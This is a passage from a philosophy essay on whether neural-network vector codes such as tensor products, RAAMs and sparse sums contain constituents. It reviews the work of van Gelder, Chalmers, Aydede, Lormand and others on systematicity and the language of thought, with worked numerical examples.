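Several defenders of neural networks accepted Fodor and McLaughlin's main premise, that a summed vector contains no tokens of the vectors added to make it, but denied that this matters. They held that a representation can have structure, and a process can respond to that structure, even if no part of the representation is a symbol.

### Concatenative and functional compositionality

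The philosopher Tim van Gelder supplied the usual terms for this position in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989). In his account, all compositional schemes have a set of primitive types, such as the letters and connectives of logic, and a usually unlimited set of expression types, such as P&Q. They also have constituency relations between types, so that P is a constituent of P&Q. This describes only types, so it leaves open what a token of P&Q looks like.

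Familiar languages meet two further conditions. Their primitive tokens are symbols, physical patterns that one can reliably tell apart. They also combine symbols concatenatively, so a token of the whole literally contains a token of each constituent. For each constituent, some "part or feature" of the whole must meet the criteria for being a token of that constituent. For example, a written "(P&Q)" contains a written "P".

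A scheme without concatenation can still be functionally compositional, but it needs general, effective and reliable processes for building wholes from their constituents and breaking the wholes back down into those constituents.

Van Gelder illustrates this with Gödel numbering, a method from mathematical logic that gives every formula its own number. Let the negation sign have the number 3 and P the number 5. The number for ~P is then 2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944. Dividing 1944 by 2 as often as possible (three times) and then by 3 (five times) recovers the numbers 3 and 5, which identify the two symbols in order. These numerals can express everything that the ordinary notation can. But the numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5. Van Gelder notes that every printed 5 has a flat top, and nothing in 1944 has one. The digits 1, 9 and 4 are not constituents of the formula either.

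The tensor product for "John loves Mary" resembles this numeral. Nobody can find John's vector by looking at (3, 1, 1, 4, −2, 1), but unbinding recovers it exactly, so the scheme is functionally compositional. It is less clear whether the sparse sums in a language model are functionally compositional. In the pentagon of five features, an absent feature could have a higher readout than the two active ones, so linear readout alone cannot reliably decompose that sum.

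Van Gelder argues that classical theorists cannot accept a functional scheme, even as an implementation. He quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, whose definition of a physical symbol system requires the symbols in an expression to be physically related at any given instant, such as by being next to one another. Symbols must be present at that instant to be related, so symbols that appear only after further processing do not satisfy the definition. Anyone who gives up concatenation therefore needs a different explanation of how the processing works, and classicists predict that nobody will find one.

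Van Gelder thought that vectors might explain systematicity without containing parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain it by saying that representations with similar structures play similar roles in thought, but vectors can have similar structures too. His example is the recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a network devised by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack that compresses a sequence or a tree into one pattern of activity. The network can recover the items in the right order, yet nothing in the pattern looks like a token of any of them. Patterns that the network builds in grammatically similar ways tend to lie close together in activation space, and a later process could respond to their positions.

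Van Gelder insisted that connectionist representations have internal structure, though not a structure of symbols. His slogan for the connectionist view, "representations of structure need not be structured representations", therefore overstates his position. He admitted that connectionists had scarcely begun to build processes that use this internal structure. He thought the best argument for the classical view might be that such processes could not feasibly be built for the full range of human thought.

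### Symbols that explain and units that cause

Smolensky gives symbols a larger role than van Gelder, who denies that Pollack's patterns are symbolic. Smolensky wrote in 1992 that mental representations are patterns of activity at a lower level of analysis, and that at a higher level "these same representations constitute symbolic structures". At the higher level, a representation is a set of fillers bound to roles, and at the lower level it is a vector, the sum of the tensor products of each filler with its role.

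Smolensky defended this view at length in a 1995 reply to Fodor and McLaughlin. McLaughlin's *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997) answers only part of that reply. Smolensky holds that the constituents help to explain behaviour, while the causal laws apply at the level of units. Fodor objects to this separation when he complains about an "acausal" explanation.

Guarini calls such a system split-level and explains the idea by comparison with programming languages. A Pascal program runs on machine code, but one can work out everything it will do from the Pascal alone. Guarini makes this his test of implementation, so that a lower-level account implements a higher-level one if and only if the higher-level account is a complete and precise algorithm for how the system changes. Smolensky claims that networks with nonlinear units and distributed representations fail this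 test, because only the account in terms of units is complete.

In the two-unit code, red is (1, 1) and square is (1, −1). Suppose a layer applies ReLU to each unit. Red stays (1, 1) and square becomes (1, 0), and these outputs add up to (2, 1). But the pattern for a red square is the sum of the original patterns, (2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. So one cannot predict the layer's output for a red square by adding its outputs for red and square, and needs the values on the units instead.

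Fodor and McLaughlin had replied that one can always gain precision by descending a level, from units to molecules or from molecules to quarks, without making the higher level illegitimate. Guarini agrees but thinks they have missed how a classical system differs from a split-level one. If a network's hardware never failed, an account in terms of symbols would predict every step of a classical system running on it, but would still be incomplete for a split-level system.

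Guarini has another argument that does not depend on nonlinear units. Classical processes manipulate constituents, and a tensor product has none. The causal steps that unbind John from a vector therefore do not correspond one to one with the steps that pick a word out of a sentence, so the network does not implement a classical system. He concludes that if minds work like this, there is no language of thought, though there may still be mental representations. Having a thought would mean standing in some relation to a vector that expresses a proposition.

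The conclusion follows from Guarini's definition of implementation, but his network is an awkward example because every query puts a token of the filler on its own separate units. A classicist could say that the binding units are storage and that the thinking happens after retrieval.

### From active to passive without decomposition

The philosopher David Chalmers rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion, but he accepted that a network is essentially implementing classical symbol processing if it always has to extract the constituents before it can do anything else (*Connectionism and compositionality*, 1993). He wanted an operation that works on the compressed code directly, and he thought the experiment in his 1990 conference paper, *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, provided one.

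The task was to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". The subject, verb and object slots could each take one of five words, which gives 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. Each word had its own code over 13 units.

A RAAM encoded the sentences. Its input layer has 39 units and holds three 13-unit items side by side. The hidden layer has 13 units, and the output layer has 39. Training adjusts the weights until the output matches the input, so the 13 hidden values have to carry enough information to restore all three items. The hidden pattern is the same size as the code for a word, so it can go back into the input layer as one item in a larger structure.

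The RAAM compresses an active sentence in a single pass, with John, love and Michael as the three items. A passive sentence has two inner branches, "is love" and "by John", each with a blank as its third item. The RAAM compresses each branch to 13 numbers, then compresses Michael and the two branches together. Both kinds of sentence end up as 13 numbers. After training on all 250 sentences, the RAAM could decode every one correctly.

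Chalmers then trained a separate network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive counterpart. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs of sentences and kept back the other 50. When he gave the network the 50 remaining active codes and had the RAAM decode the results, all 50 came out as the correct passive sentences. Turning passive sentences into active ones also worked 100 per cent of the time.

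The second network did not first produce the codes for John, love and Michael and then rearrange them. Chalmers decoded the output only afterwards, to check the answer. The network also could not have memorised a list of pairs, because a list would not have covered the 50 new sentences. Chalmers concludes that the structure in a distributed code can guide a process directly, contrary to what Fodor and McLaughlin claimed.

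He attributes the success to what he calls the movability of distributed representations. A code with one fixed unit for each word cannot represent who loves whom, but in a tensor product John's contribution can shift to other units when his role changes. In a RAAM, all items share the same hidden units, but an item's effect on them depends on its position in the tree. Classical machines can also move symbols, since they can write a symbol on any square of the tape. So movability explains how a network can represent order, but not why it could do so without tokens.

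The experiment does not settle whether there were tokens. Three on-off units can distinguish eight words, more than the five needed, so nine units would be enough to give each of the three slots its own pool. The hidden layer had thirteen units, so its size does not rule out a concatenative code, and neither does the perfect score. One would have to examine the hidden patterns to find out.

The test sentences were also new to only one of the two networks, because the RAAM had trained on all of them. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* notes that the RAAM showed only limited generalisation when Chalmers trained it on a random sample. The paper attributes this to the codes he chose for the words and reports perfect generalisation with different codes. If that is right, the weakness was in this set-up rather than in RAAMs in general.

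Hammerton (1998), in *Exploiting Holistic Computation*, questions whether a system that operates on a structure without decomposing it must be non-classical. He describes holistic computation as acting on all the constituents of an object at once, and argues that it is neither restricted to connectionist systems nor dependent on holistic representations. For example, a machine with separate slots for the two names could swap them in a single parallel step, operating on classical tokens without extracting them one after another. Hammerton also evaluated a variant, the Sequential RAAM, and found it less effective for holistic computation than it had first appeared.

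### A symbol that was not in the training set

Chalmers's test sentences were new combinations of familiar words, and with 75 training sentences each word had almost certainly occurred in each of its positions. Hadley had called a network strongly systematic only if it could handle words in grammatical positions where they had never appeared in training. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, proposed their own scale of novelty. Level 1 is Chalmers's kind of novelty, level 2 requires new positions, and level 3 requires a constituent that was absent from training. Level 4 requires more deeply nested expressions, and level 5 requires both deeper nesting and new constituents.

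Niklasson and van Gelder's network had to rewrite A→B as ~A∨B, and the reverse. A could be any of the letters p, q, r and s. B could be a single letter, or an implication or disjunction between two letters, which makes 4 + 16 + 16 = 36 possibilities. With four choices for A and two directions, there are 4 × 36 × 2 = 288 inferences. They trained the network on the 126 inferences that do not contain s and tested it on the 162 that do. It got all 162 right in each of five runs from different random starting weights.

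They tested Hadley's requirement by putting s back into the training set, but only in formulas where it never stood to the left of a connective. This left 168 training inferences. The network again made no errors on the whole set in any of the five runs.

The model resembled Chalmers's, except that the encoder and the transformation network trained together, so errors in the transformation also adjusted the encoder. The codes therefore developed partly to suit the task, which affects how to interpret the result.

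The network also needed some information about s. A person cannot properly use an unfamiliar word such as "zork" without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb, and Niklasson and van Gelder thought it unreasonable to expect more of a network. They used another network to generate the letters' codes from a small hierarchy of classes. To introduce s, they gave this second network a new input pattern and the code for "proposition", without further training. The resulting code represented s as another proposition letter.

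A critic could object that the modellers thereby supplied most of the answer. The objection is fair if the question is how a mind learns grammatical categories. It is weaker against the claim about structure, because a classical program also needs s to be classified as a proposition letter before it can apply the rule. The modellers did not show success at levels 4 and 5, and they describe the model as much too crude to be a serious account of human capacities.

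The modellers also examined a smaller version of the network, with three letters, no negation and eight hidden units. The 18 formulas formed a regular pattern in activation space, and those containing s lay between the ones with familiar letters, which explains why the network could handle s. But one hidden unit was the obvious way to tell implications from disjunctions, although the modellers say other units would also work. If a unit marks the connective in every formula, a classicist can ask why its activity isn't a token of the connective. That activity is at least a "part or feature" of the pattern, which is all that van Gelder's own definition of concatenation requires.

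### What a small network can prove

These experiments bear on whether structure-sensitive processing is possible without tokens of the parts. Their size hardly matters for this question, because Fodor and McLaughlin's causal claim is general and one clear counterexample would refute it. To be a counterexample, a network must succeed on new cases because of their structure, and its codes must lack tokens of the parts. There is good evidence that the networks succeeded but weaker evidence that their codes lacked tokens, and for the logic network the evidence about tokens is mixed.

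Neither experiment shows that people think this way. Chalmers himself points out that nobody needs to encounter more than half of all possible sentences before learning to form the passive.

Fodor and McLaughlin anticipated models like these in their 1990 paper, after a reviewer asked whether Smolensky could build a mechanism that responds to the components without making them explicit. They answered that such a mechanism would still not explain how systematicity could be a law. A RAAM has to learn its codes and may learn them badly, so it lacks the guarantee that Guarini found in tensor product networks.

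Chalmers has a different answer for trained networks. A human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody infers from this that human systematicity is an accident. He argues that the test is whether the system would still have become systematic if it had developed in other circumstances. Connectionists would need to identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and then show that normal development reliably produces that property. In his view they had done the first but not the second, because so little was known about psychological development. Niklasson and van Gelder offer their five successful runs as evidence that their network is systematic by necessity, at least where learning is concerned. The runs show that the result didn't depend on lucky starting weights, but all five used the same architecture and training material, so they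 provide little evidence about other circumstances.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody had specified what would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They described systematicity loosely, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observes that it was generally unclear whether the models proposed as answers met the challenge. Niklasson and van Gelder add that without firmer facts about people, one also cannot tell whether a classical architecture explains their systematicity.

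Chalmers also thought that the dispute mattered less than either side supposed. He imagined two behaviourists telling the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or accept it and merely implement behaviourism. The psychologists could reply that conditioning is only one thing a mind does. Likewise, even if networks handled sentence structure in a classical way, they might still provide a different account of perception, memory or motor control. This defends connectionism as a research programme, but it gives up the claim that structure needs no contained parts.

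### Whether there are two kinds of compositionality

In *Two Spurious Varieties of Compositionality* (1996), Manuel García-Carpintero denies that van Gelder found a rival explanation of systematicity. His argument depends on what "concatenative" means. Some of van Gelder's remarks suggest a narrow sense, which does allow another kind of compositionality, but not one that is an alternative to a language of thought. Van Gelder's explicit definition is wider, and García-Carpintero sees no reason to think that a scheme that is non-concatenative in this sense could explain systematicity.

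The objection is convincing if concatenation is taken in the narrow sense, which requires the parts to be visible pieces of the whole, like the words in a written sentence. An ordinary computer that scatters the parts of an expression across its memory would fail this test, yet Fodor and Pylyshyn regard such a computer as classical. Aydede later argued that even schemes like Smolensky's could count as classical.

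The objection is less secure for the wider sense, because it relies on the same causal claim that Fodor and McLaughlin left without support. But it does show how broad van Gelder's phrase "part or feature" is. One feature of the vector (2, 0) is that its dot product with the pattern for red is 2. If this feature is enough for a token of "red", the sum is concatenative and van Gelder's contrast disappears. Otherwise, he needs to say which features are enough. The flat top of a 5 settles the question for numerals, but there is no equally obvious test for patterns of activity.

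Ivan Vegner and colleagues, in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), distinguish a model's ability to give correct outputs for systematically related inputs from systematic relations among its internal representations. They point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for systematic representations, whereas most tests of machine-learning models measure behaviour. Chalmers's 50 correct passives and the 162 correct inferences are behavioural results that many different internal codes could produce, including codes with a separate pool of units for each slot. The layout of the 18 formulas in the smaller logic network is evidence about representations, and in that layout one unit appears to mark the connective.

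## The view that vector schemes can still be a language of thought

A language of thought is a system of mental symbols that combine as words do in sentences. Fodor, McLaughlin and most of their opponents assumed that a network lacks one if its complex representations contain no tokens of their parts. Aydede argues that a language of thought does not need contained parts, so a network that adds vectors could have one. Lormand argues that it does need them, in the most literal sense, but that the connectionist models have them, at least during reasoning.

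### A logic without a notation

Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical model as one whose representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics and whose processes are sensitive to this structure. Some connectionists say that their networks meet both conditions but are still not classical. Aydede replies that any such network would have a language of thought by definition, and that how it meets the conditions is a question about implementation.

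He supports this by describing elementary logic without choosing any symbols for it. The logic has a set of distinct atomic sentences and three operations. Negation takes one sentence, and conjunction and disjunction each take two. The output of an operation is also a sentence, and its constituents are the sentences the operation took as input. This definition doesn't require the output to have those sentences inside it.

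Each operation must give different outputs for different inputs, and no two operations may give the same output. No operation may return the sentence it started from. A mechanical procedure must also be able to find, for any complex sentence, the operation and inputs that produced it. The last thing the logic needs is rules of inference, such as one that allows either conjunct to be derived from a conjunction.

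Writing this logic down, or building it into a machine, also requires a physical test for each atomic sentence and a physical way of carrying out the operations. No token may pass the test for two atomic sentences. Textbooks usually provide the tests by printing an example of each sentence, such as "A", and trusting the reader to see which marks count as the same letter. The familiar way to conjoin two sentences is to write them side by side with "&" between them and brackets around the whole, which makes the notation concatenative.

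Gödel numbering is another way. Suppose someone learns logic with numerals from the start. The atomic sentences are 2 and 3, the negation of x is 5ˣ, and the conjunction of x and y is 2ˣ × 3ʸ. The conjunction of 2 and 3 is then 2² × 3³ = 108. To derive the first conjunct, one counts how many times 2 divides 108 (twice), and to derive the second, how many times 3 does (three times). The printed numeral 108 has no 2 or 3. Reversing the conjuncts gives 2³ × 3² = 72, which has a printed 2 only by accident.

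Aydede argues that such numerals can be the only symbols the language has. They need not encode formulas that someone first wrote in the ordinary way, and the student in the example never translates anything.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's formula for complex symbols, F[P&Q] = B(F[P], F[Q]), can be read in a way that fits this account. They took B to be a physical relation that joins the state for P to the state for Q, which requires both states to exist. But B can also be read as an operation that takes two states and produces a third, after which the first two may disappear. Aydede suggests thinking of the operations as black boxes of this kind. Pollack's compression network is an example. It carries out conjunction when its middle item is a vector for "and" and disjunction when that item is a vector for "or".

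Aydede grants for the sake of argument that connectionist schemes meet his conditions, but not all the schemes described so far do. Plain addition fails whenever order matters. The tensor product for "John loves Mary" passes because unbinding recovers every filler. The pentagon of five features fails because adding features 1 and 3 at full strength gives the same vector as feature 2 at a strength of 0.62, so no procedure could tell the two inputs apart. A sparse sum in a much larger space could pass if recovery works virtually every time under normal conditions, the standard of reliability that Aydede takes from the philosopher John Haugeland.

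A scheme that passes has syntactic structure in the same sense as a written language. Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that tensor products represent structure but do not have it is then supported only by their stipulation about constituents. I think Aydede is right about this. But his argument shows only that the added vectors can be constituents without being present in the sum, because he uses "constituent" in a sense that doesn't require them to be present.

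### What a process has to detect

Fodor and McLaughlin's deeper worry was about processing, and Aydede is more cautious on this point. A process that follows rules of logic must have access to a sentence's form, such as whether it is a disjunction, and to the identity of its constituents. For example, deriving B from "A or B" and "not A" requires checking that the sentence negated in the second premise is one of the alternatives in the first. Concatenation guarantees that this information is available, because the parts are still present for the process to compare.

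But the information could be available in some other form. Fodor compared the syntax of a symbol to the shape of a key, which determines the locks it will open. Aydede extends the comparison to any physical property that varies with the symbol's structure and affects the process that uses the symbol. In a network, this property could be the position of a vector in activation space. He suggests that the encoder in Chalmers's experiment had placed sentences of the same form in the same region, and that the second network had learned to respond to that region. He did not analyse the network numerically, so this was a guess. But he says the network's success on new sentences would be a miracle if no such property were responsible. A network that relied on such a property would be sensitive to structure in the way that a language of thought requires.

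A process can use a vector's region to detect that a sentence is passive, but the identity of each constituent is harder to preserve as sentences become longer and more deeply nested. Aydede says he doesn't know whether the properties that carry this information can also drive the processing directly. When he wrote in 1997, no network could do this reliably for a whole formal domain such as first-order logic. He therefore concludes only that if networks can ever do it, they will have a new kind of language of thought.

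Aydede does not restrict the term to concatenative systems because philosophers introduced the language of thought to explain certain facts, and he argues that explaining them does not require contained parts. The most important of these facts, in his view, is that a physical system can think at all. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he lets go. His belief and desire caused the movement, and they would also have made sense of it as a deliberate act, but he did not choose to let go. In real reasoning, by contrast, the properties that make a step sensible are also the ones that cause it. Structured symbols explain how this could happen in a machine, because the machine responds to physical properties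 that correspond to logical form. That explanation works equally well whether the physical property is a row of letters or a pattern of activity.

### Whether anything is left to dispute

On Aydede's account, Smolensky's networks, if they work, belong to the tradition that Smolensky thought he was replacing. Aydede would sort languages of thought into concatenative and non-concatenative ones, and he notes that the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson made a similar claim in 1992. He agrees with Smolensky that tensor products do not merely implement a classical machine, as machine code implements a Pascal program, but he thinks Smolensky was wrong to infer that they are a radical alternative.

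Tetzlaff describes the same common ground but still counts Fodor's and Smolensky's theories as rivals. He lists four assumptions they share: thinking requires mental representations, some of these are complex, mental processes are sensitive to their constituent structure, and the content of a complex representation depends on its constituents and structure. The last three are close to what Aydede regards as sufficient for a language of thought. Tetzlaff can treat them as neutral between the theories because he leaves open, at this stage, whether a constituent is a part of the whole or stands in some more abstract relation to it. He considers the theories rivals because they disagree about that relation and about what mental processes respond to.

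Part of this disagreement is about what the term "language of thought" should cover. But Tetzlaff also holds that the vectors in a sum play no causal role in later operations on it, and widening the definition does not refute this claim.

McLaughlin did not adopt the wider definition after 1990. According to Aydede, McLaughlin repeated in 1993 the charge that such codes represent structure without having it, this time against Chalmers. He also objected that Chalmers had left out tense and the agreement of noun and verb, the difficulties that had led the linguist Noam Chomsky to propose a deeper structure behind active and passive sentences. Aydede accepts this objection as it applies to English but thinks it is irrelevant, since Chalmers could have used rules of logic instead. In his 1997 reply to Smolensky, McLaughlin left a fuller discussion for another occasion. In the abstract of a later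 talk, *ICS Architectures Classical Constituents and Systematicity* (2003), he still described the challenge to connectionists as explaining systematicity and productivity without implementing a language of thought, and he proposed to examine critically Smolensky's claim to have met it.

This way of putting the challenge has an odd result under Aydede's definition if "implementing" a language of thought simply means having one. A network with structured vectors and processes sensitive to them would fail however well it performed, because it would have a language of thought. Only a network that explained systematicity without structured representations could pass. So McLaughlin needs the narrower definition, or something like it, for Smolensky's proposal to be a candidate.

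### Parts in the literal sense

Lormand keeps a stricter standard, on which a complex mental symbol must have other symbols as parts in space or time, and its content must depend on theirs. Written words, for example, are spatial parts of a sentence, and spoken words are temporal parts. He points out that Fodor had repeatedly insisted on literal parthood, and that the 1990 definition appears weaker because it requires only that the part be tokened whenever the whole is.

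Lormand adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Davies, an imaginary drinks machine that takes four kinds of coin. Round coins produce coffee and square ones tea, while red coins add milk and blue ones don't. If we treat an inserted coin as the machine's thought about what the customer wants, these thoughts are systematic. The machine has separate mechanisms that respond to shape and to colour, so if it can handle a round red coin and a square blue one, it can also handle a round blue coin and a square red one. Davies counts the coins as syntactically complex, but Lormand does not, because a coin's roundness is in exactly the same place as its redness, so neither is a spatial part of anything. He worries that if such cases counted, having systematic thoughts would almost amount to having a language of thought, and a language of thought could then no longer substantively explain why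 thoughts are systematic. This is also a fair worry about Aydede's definition, which seems to admit the coins, though only as a very small language.

Lormand applies this standard to Smolensky's cup of coffee. Smolensky had said that the pattern left after subtracting the empty cup represents coffee in the context of a cup. Lormand thinks this is the wrong content. If one unit means hot liquid when it is on, and another means burnt odour, then the two together should mean hot liquid and burnt odour. On his reading, the whole pattern is a conjunction whose conjuncts are the states of separate units, and these are literal spatial parts of the pattern. As evidence, he points out that the pattern would not respond to a cup of dried coffee or coffee beans, whereas a symbol for coffee in a cup should.

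Smolensky also said that a family resemblance unites the various coffee patterns, such as those for liquid in a cup, granules in a can and beans on a tree. Lormand replies that a system could have all these patterns without representing the liquid, granules and beans as the same stuff. Something would have to classify them together, and he asks why that thing would not be an ordinary, context-independent symbol for coffee.

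The reading is plausible for this example, but Lormand writes the pattern as a formula in which a single x is a hot liquid and has a burnt odour, and no unit corresponds to x. Hot water next to a burnt pan could switch on the same two units. He also allows the units to stand for whole propositions joined by "and", which avoids this problem, but then the pattern no longer means that one thing has both properties. More importantly for vector sums, the reading requires each unit to have its own meaning. When red is (1, 1) and square is (1, −1), neither unit does, so the vector for a red square, (2, 0), has no units that could serve as conjuncts.

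### Regenerating the parts

Lormand argues differently about codes like this. He concedes that a non-concatenative symbol has no constituents. But the language of thought hypothesis has never required every mental symbol to be complex, so a network only has to use complex symbols somewhere, and he thinks it must use them for inference.

Lormand asks us to imagine tiny clerks in the head who write English sentences on blackboards. When the boards fill up, the clerks store each sentence as an abbreviation, perhaps a Gödel number, and expand it again when they need to reason with it. Nobody would deny that these clerks use a language. Lormand says that a network that stores "there is a cup with coffee and white sugar" as a compressed code uses one too. To plan breakfast with this belief, the network must recover a symbol for the cup, as opposed to a can or a supermarket, and a symbol for its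 contents. It must also keep the two together, or it will lose the information that the coffee is in the cup. Symbols held together in this way are parts of a complex symbol.

A designer could avoid this by connecting the compressed codes directly, so that one activates another without any expansion. Lormand objects that, without the parts, the network could not match a general rule to new cases. A person can apply a rule such as "if I want some X and there is some in container Y, find Y" to coffee in a cup and to tools in a hardware store. Lormand argues that the network would need separate information about each case, which would return it to mere association.

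The argument assumes that a compressed code is in effect a "blob", whose internal structure may have little to do with that of codes for similar contents. Some codes are like this, but tensor products are not. In the example used earlier, "John loves Mary" is (3, 1, 1, 4, −2, 1) and "Mary loves John" is (3, −1, 1, 4, 2, 1), which differ only in the signs of units 2 and 5. This is because changing the sign of the middle entry turns the subject vector, (1, 1, 0), into the object vector, (1, −1, 0), and vice versa, but leaves the verb vector unchanged. A network that flips the signs of units 2 and 5 will therefore exchange subject and object in every sentence the scheme can encode, including sentences about people it has never encountered. It does this without John's vector or Mary's ever appearing on units of its own.

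This is a general rule that applies to new cases without regenerating any parts, which Lormand thought impossible. Chalmers's network, which trained on some of the 125 active sentences and then transformed all the others correctly, is evidence that training can produce such operations too. The counterexample is simple, however. Exchanging the two names is a valid inference for "is married to" but not for "loves", so a reasoner would also have to check the verb, and in this code units 3 and 6 encode only the verb. Inferences that compare a constituent of one sentence with a constituent of another, like the one from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", require more than this. Lormand's claim may still hold for some of these, but he needs a specific argument for each one, because the lack of contained parts is not enough to establish it.

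### Particles and waves

Lormand also gives a more general argument that networks need literal parts. A system like the drinks machine combines its symbols by being in several states at once in the same place. He says there are too few such states. A single unit has only two that matter at any moment, its activation level and its threshold, so it could combine at most two ideas into a thought, while English sentences easily run to twenty words.

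A group of units has more states, but Lormand denies that these states share a location. He locates a state by what it can influence and how soon. If two units are far enough apart, the activation of one cannot affect the other until a signal has travelled between them, and we can explain this delay only if each activation is located at its own unit. Combinations of these activations then have spatial parts. The combinations in a network therefore either have literal parts or are very small.

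For contrast, Lormand describes a "wave model", which the philosopher Wayne Davis suggested to him. In this model, the mind works like a loudspeaker. An oboe stands for John, a trumpet for Mary and a drum for loving, and the oboe might play middle C to mark John as the one who loves. The sounds fill the same space at the same time, so none is a spatial part of the whole, yet a mind that can represent John loving Mary could also represent Mary loving John. Interference might turn large combinations into a cacophony, but the model is coherent, and if minds worked this way, thought would be systematic without a language of thought. Lormand allows that a network's connection weights may store many representations on top of one another, like waves, but he concludes that passing thoughts, which have to be patterns of activation, behave like particles.

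I don't think this conclusion holds for sums of vectors. In the state (2, 0), the strengths of red and square each depend on both units, so a later unit must receive signals from both units to respond to either feature. By Lormand's rule for locating states, red and square are therefore in the same place, the whole pair of units. He reaches the opposite result because he considers only the activation and threshold of each unit, and not properties of the pattern as a whole. Tetzlaff, a critic of connectionism, describes these networks more accurately when he says that one set of activity levels may realise many representations at once.

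The comparison with sound is very close. A digital recording of one second of music is a list of about 44,100 measurements of air pressure. To a good approximation, it is the sum of the lists that each instrument would have produced alone, and no particular measurements belong to the oboe. An activity vector is the same kind of list, with one number for each unit instead of each moment. Signals take time to travel between units, but sound also takes time to cross a room, so this delay does not distinguish the two cases.

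The claim about size also fails. Suppose a network has 8,000 units and gives each of 100,000 symbols a random direction of length 1. The dot product of two such directions is typically about 1/√8,000, or 0.011, so they are nearly orthogonal. If the network adds twenty of them at full strength, their small errors partly cancel, and the typical error in any one readout is about √(20/8,000) = 0.05. Readouts are near 1 for symbols that are present and near 0 for the rest, so a cut-off at 0.5 would almost never make a mistake, even with 100,000 symbols to check. The sum holds as many symbols as Lormand's English sentences, drawn from a vocabulary larger than most people's, and no symbol has units of its own. The cacophony grows gradually as more vectors are added. Smolensky made a similar point in 1988, when he said that tensor products saturate gracefully as structures grow.

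The calculation shows only that a network can hold many symbols at once and identify them. It doesn't give their order. Lormand's separate objection about repetition is that an object cannot be in the same state twice over. He could also deny that a readout of 1 for red amounts to a state of the network in which red occurs.

If he accepts that it does, his strict standard works against his conclusion. A network that reasoned directly on such sums would have systematic thoughts whose components overlap completely. Lormand says the language of thought hypothesis would be false if our thoughts consisted wholly of overlapping "brain waves". Aydede would say the same network had a language of thought, as long as its processes responded to the structure of the sums.

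## What counts as tokening a feature in a sum

When red and square are both active in the two-unit network, the readout for each is 1. The parties agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a readout of 1 for red counts as an occurrence of red, the way a mark of the right shape counts as an occurrence of a letter. The answer depends on the test for tokening, and the parties have used at least four.

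### Four tests

The literal-part test comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, and Lormand's stricter version requires the parts to be spatial or temporal. He applies it to states as well as objects, so the activation of one unit is a spatial part of the joint activation of that unit and its neighbour. He admits some leeway in defining the parts of a state.

Fodor and McLaughlin's definition gives a co-occurrence test, in which one must token the part whenever one tokens the whole. Passing this test does not by itself show that the whole contains the part. Suppose the spy who writes "S17" for "John loves Mary" also has orders to whisper "Mary" each time. He then tokens "Mary" whenever he tokens "S17", even though "S17" does not contain the name.

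Aydede's definition of concatenation requires that whenever someone tokens a complex symbol, some physical aspect of that token meets the identity criterion for each constituent. For a printed letter, the criterion is roughly a shape. Aydede takes this to be what Fodor and McLaughlin mean by a classical constituent. The definition excludes the whisper because it is not an aspect of the written code.

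The recovery test is the one van Gelder sets for functional compositionality, that one can reliably build the whole and get the parts back.

| | Literal part | Co-occurrence | Criterion | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gödel number | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sum with one unit per feature | Yes | Yes, if the type is a state of one unit | Yes, if the type is a state of one unit | Yes |
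| Sum of dense directions | No | Only if the type is a readout | Only if the type is a readout | Yes, while interference is small |

The "No" for dense directions under the literal-part test assumes Lormand's version of the test. Fodor and Pylyshyn require only some physical relation between part and whole, and they don't specify which. The answers in the middle columns are conditional because both tests depend on a way to tell when something is a token of "red", and neither provides one.

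### Patterns and readouts

Guarini looks for Jack's vector, (1, 1, 0), in a longer vector of alternating ones and zeros, and doesn't find it. He treats the type as a particular list of values that must appear somewhere on the units. By this criterion, a dense sum tokens its features only by accident. If red is (1, 1) and square is (1, −1), their sum is (2, 0), which does not contain the list (1, 1).

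Now let the criterion for red be a readout of at least ½. The vector (2, 0) has a readout of 1, so it meets this criterion and the corresponding one for square. Red and square then both occur whenever the network represents a red square. The same six or eight thousand activity values can pass or fail the co-occurrence test, depending on the criterion.

The whole-pattern criterion is too strict to be useful. In the code with one unit per feature, red alone is (1, 0) and a red square is (1, 1). If the type is the entire pattern, the red square doesn't contain red, even though this code was the best candidate for one whose sums have constituents. By the same standard, sentences wouldn't contain words. A page with only "Mary" on it looks different from a page with "John loves Mary", and we find the name on both because we ignore everything else on the page. Similarly, we find red in (1, 1) by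 looking at the first unit and ignoring the second, which is already a readout with weights of 1 and 0. In the dense code, the weights are ½ and ½.

A classicist could make an intermediate demand, that a feature be a fixed pattern on certain units whatever the other units are doing. This gives the expected results, since red then occurs in (1, 1) but not in (2, 0). But Fodor and Pylyshyn have little basis for insisting on it, since they do not say that the physical relation between part and whole must take this form. They also say in a footnote that, on a subtler reading of connectionism, what carries content is a total state of the machine, such as "the state of having such and such a node excited". Having a readout for red above ½ is a state of the machine in much the same sense, and the machine can be in that state and the corresponding state for square at the same time.

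The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes tokening in a way that suits this reading and doesn't require a separate object for each token. A mental representation is tokened when a mental event instantiates it, and "event" here includes enduring states, such as a longstanding belief about Abraham Lincoln.

Aydede's condition that no token may belong to more than one type is a problem for readout types, because the vector (2, 0) meets the criteria for both red and square. A defender can answer that the tokens are not the vector but two states of the network, its having one readout and its having the other, just as the roundness and redness of a coin in the drinks machine are two states of one coin. Lormand would still object that these states are not parts of anything, but the criterion test requires only an aspect.

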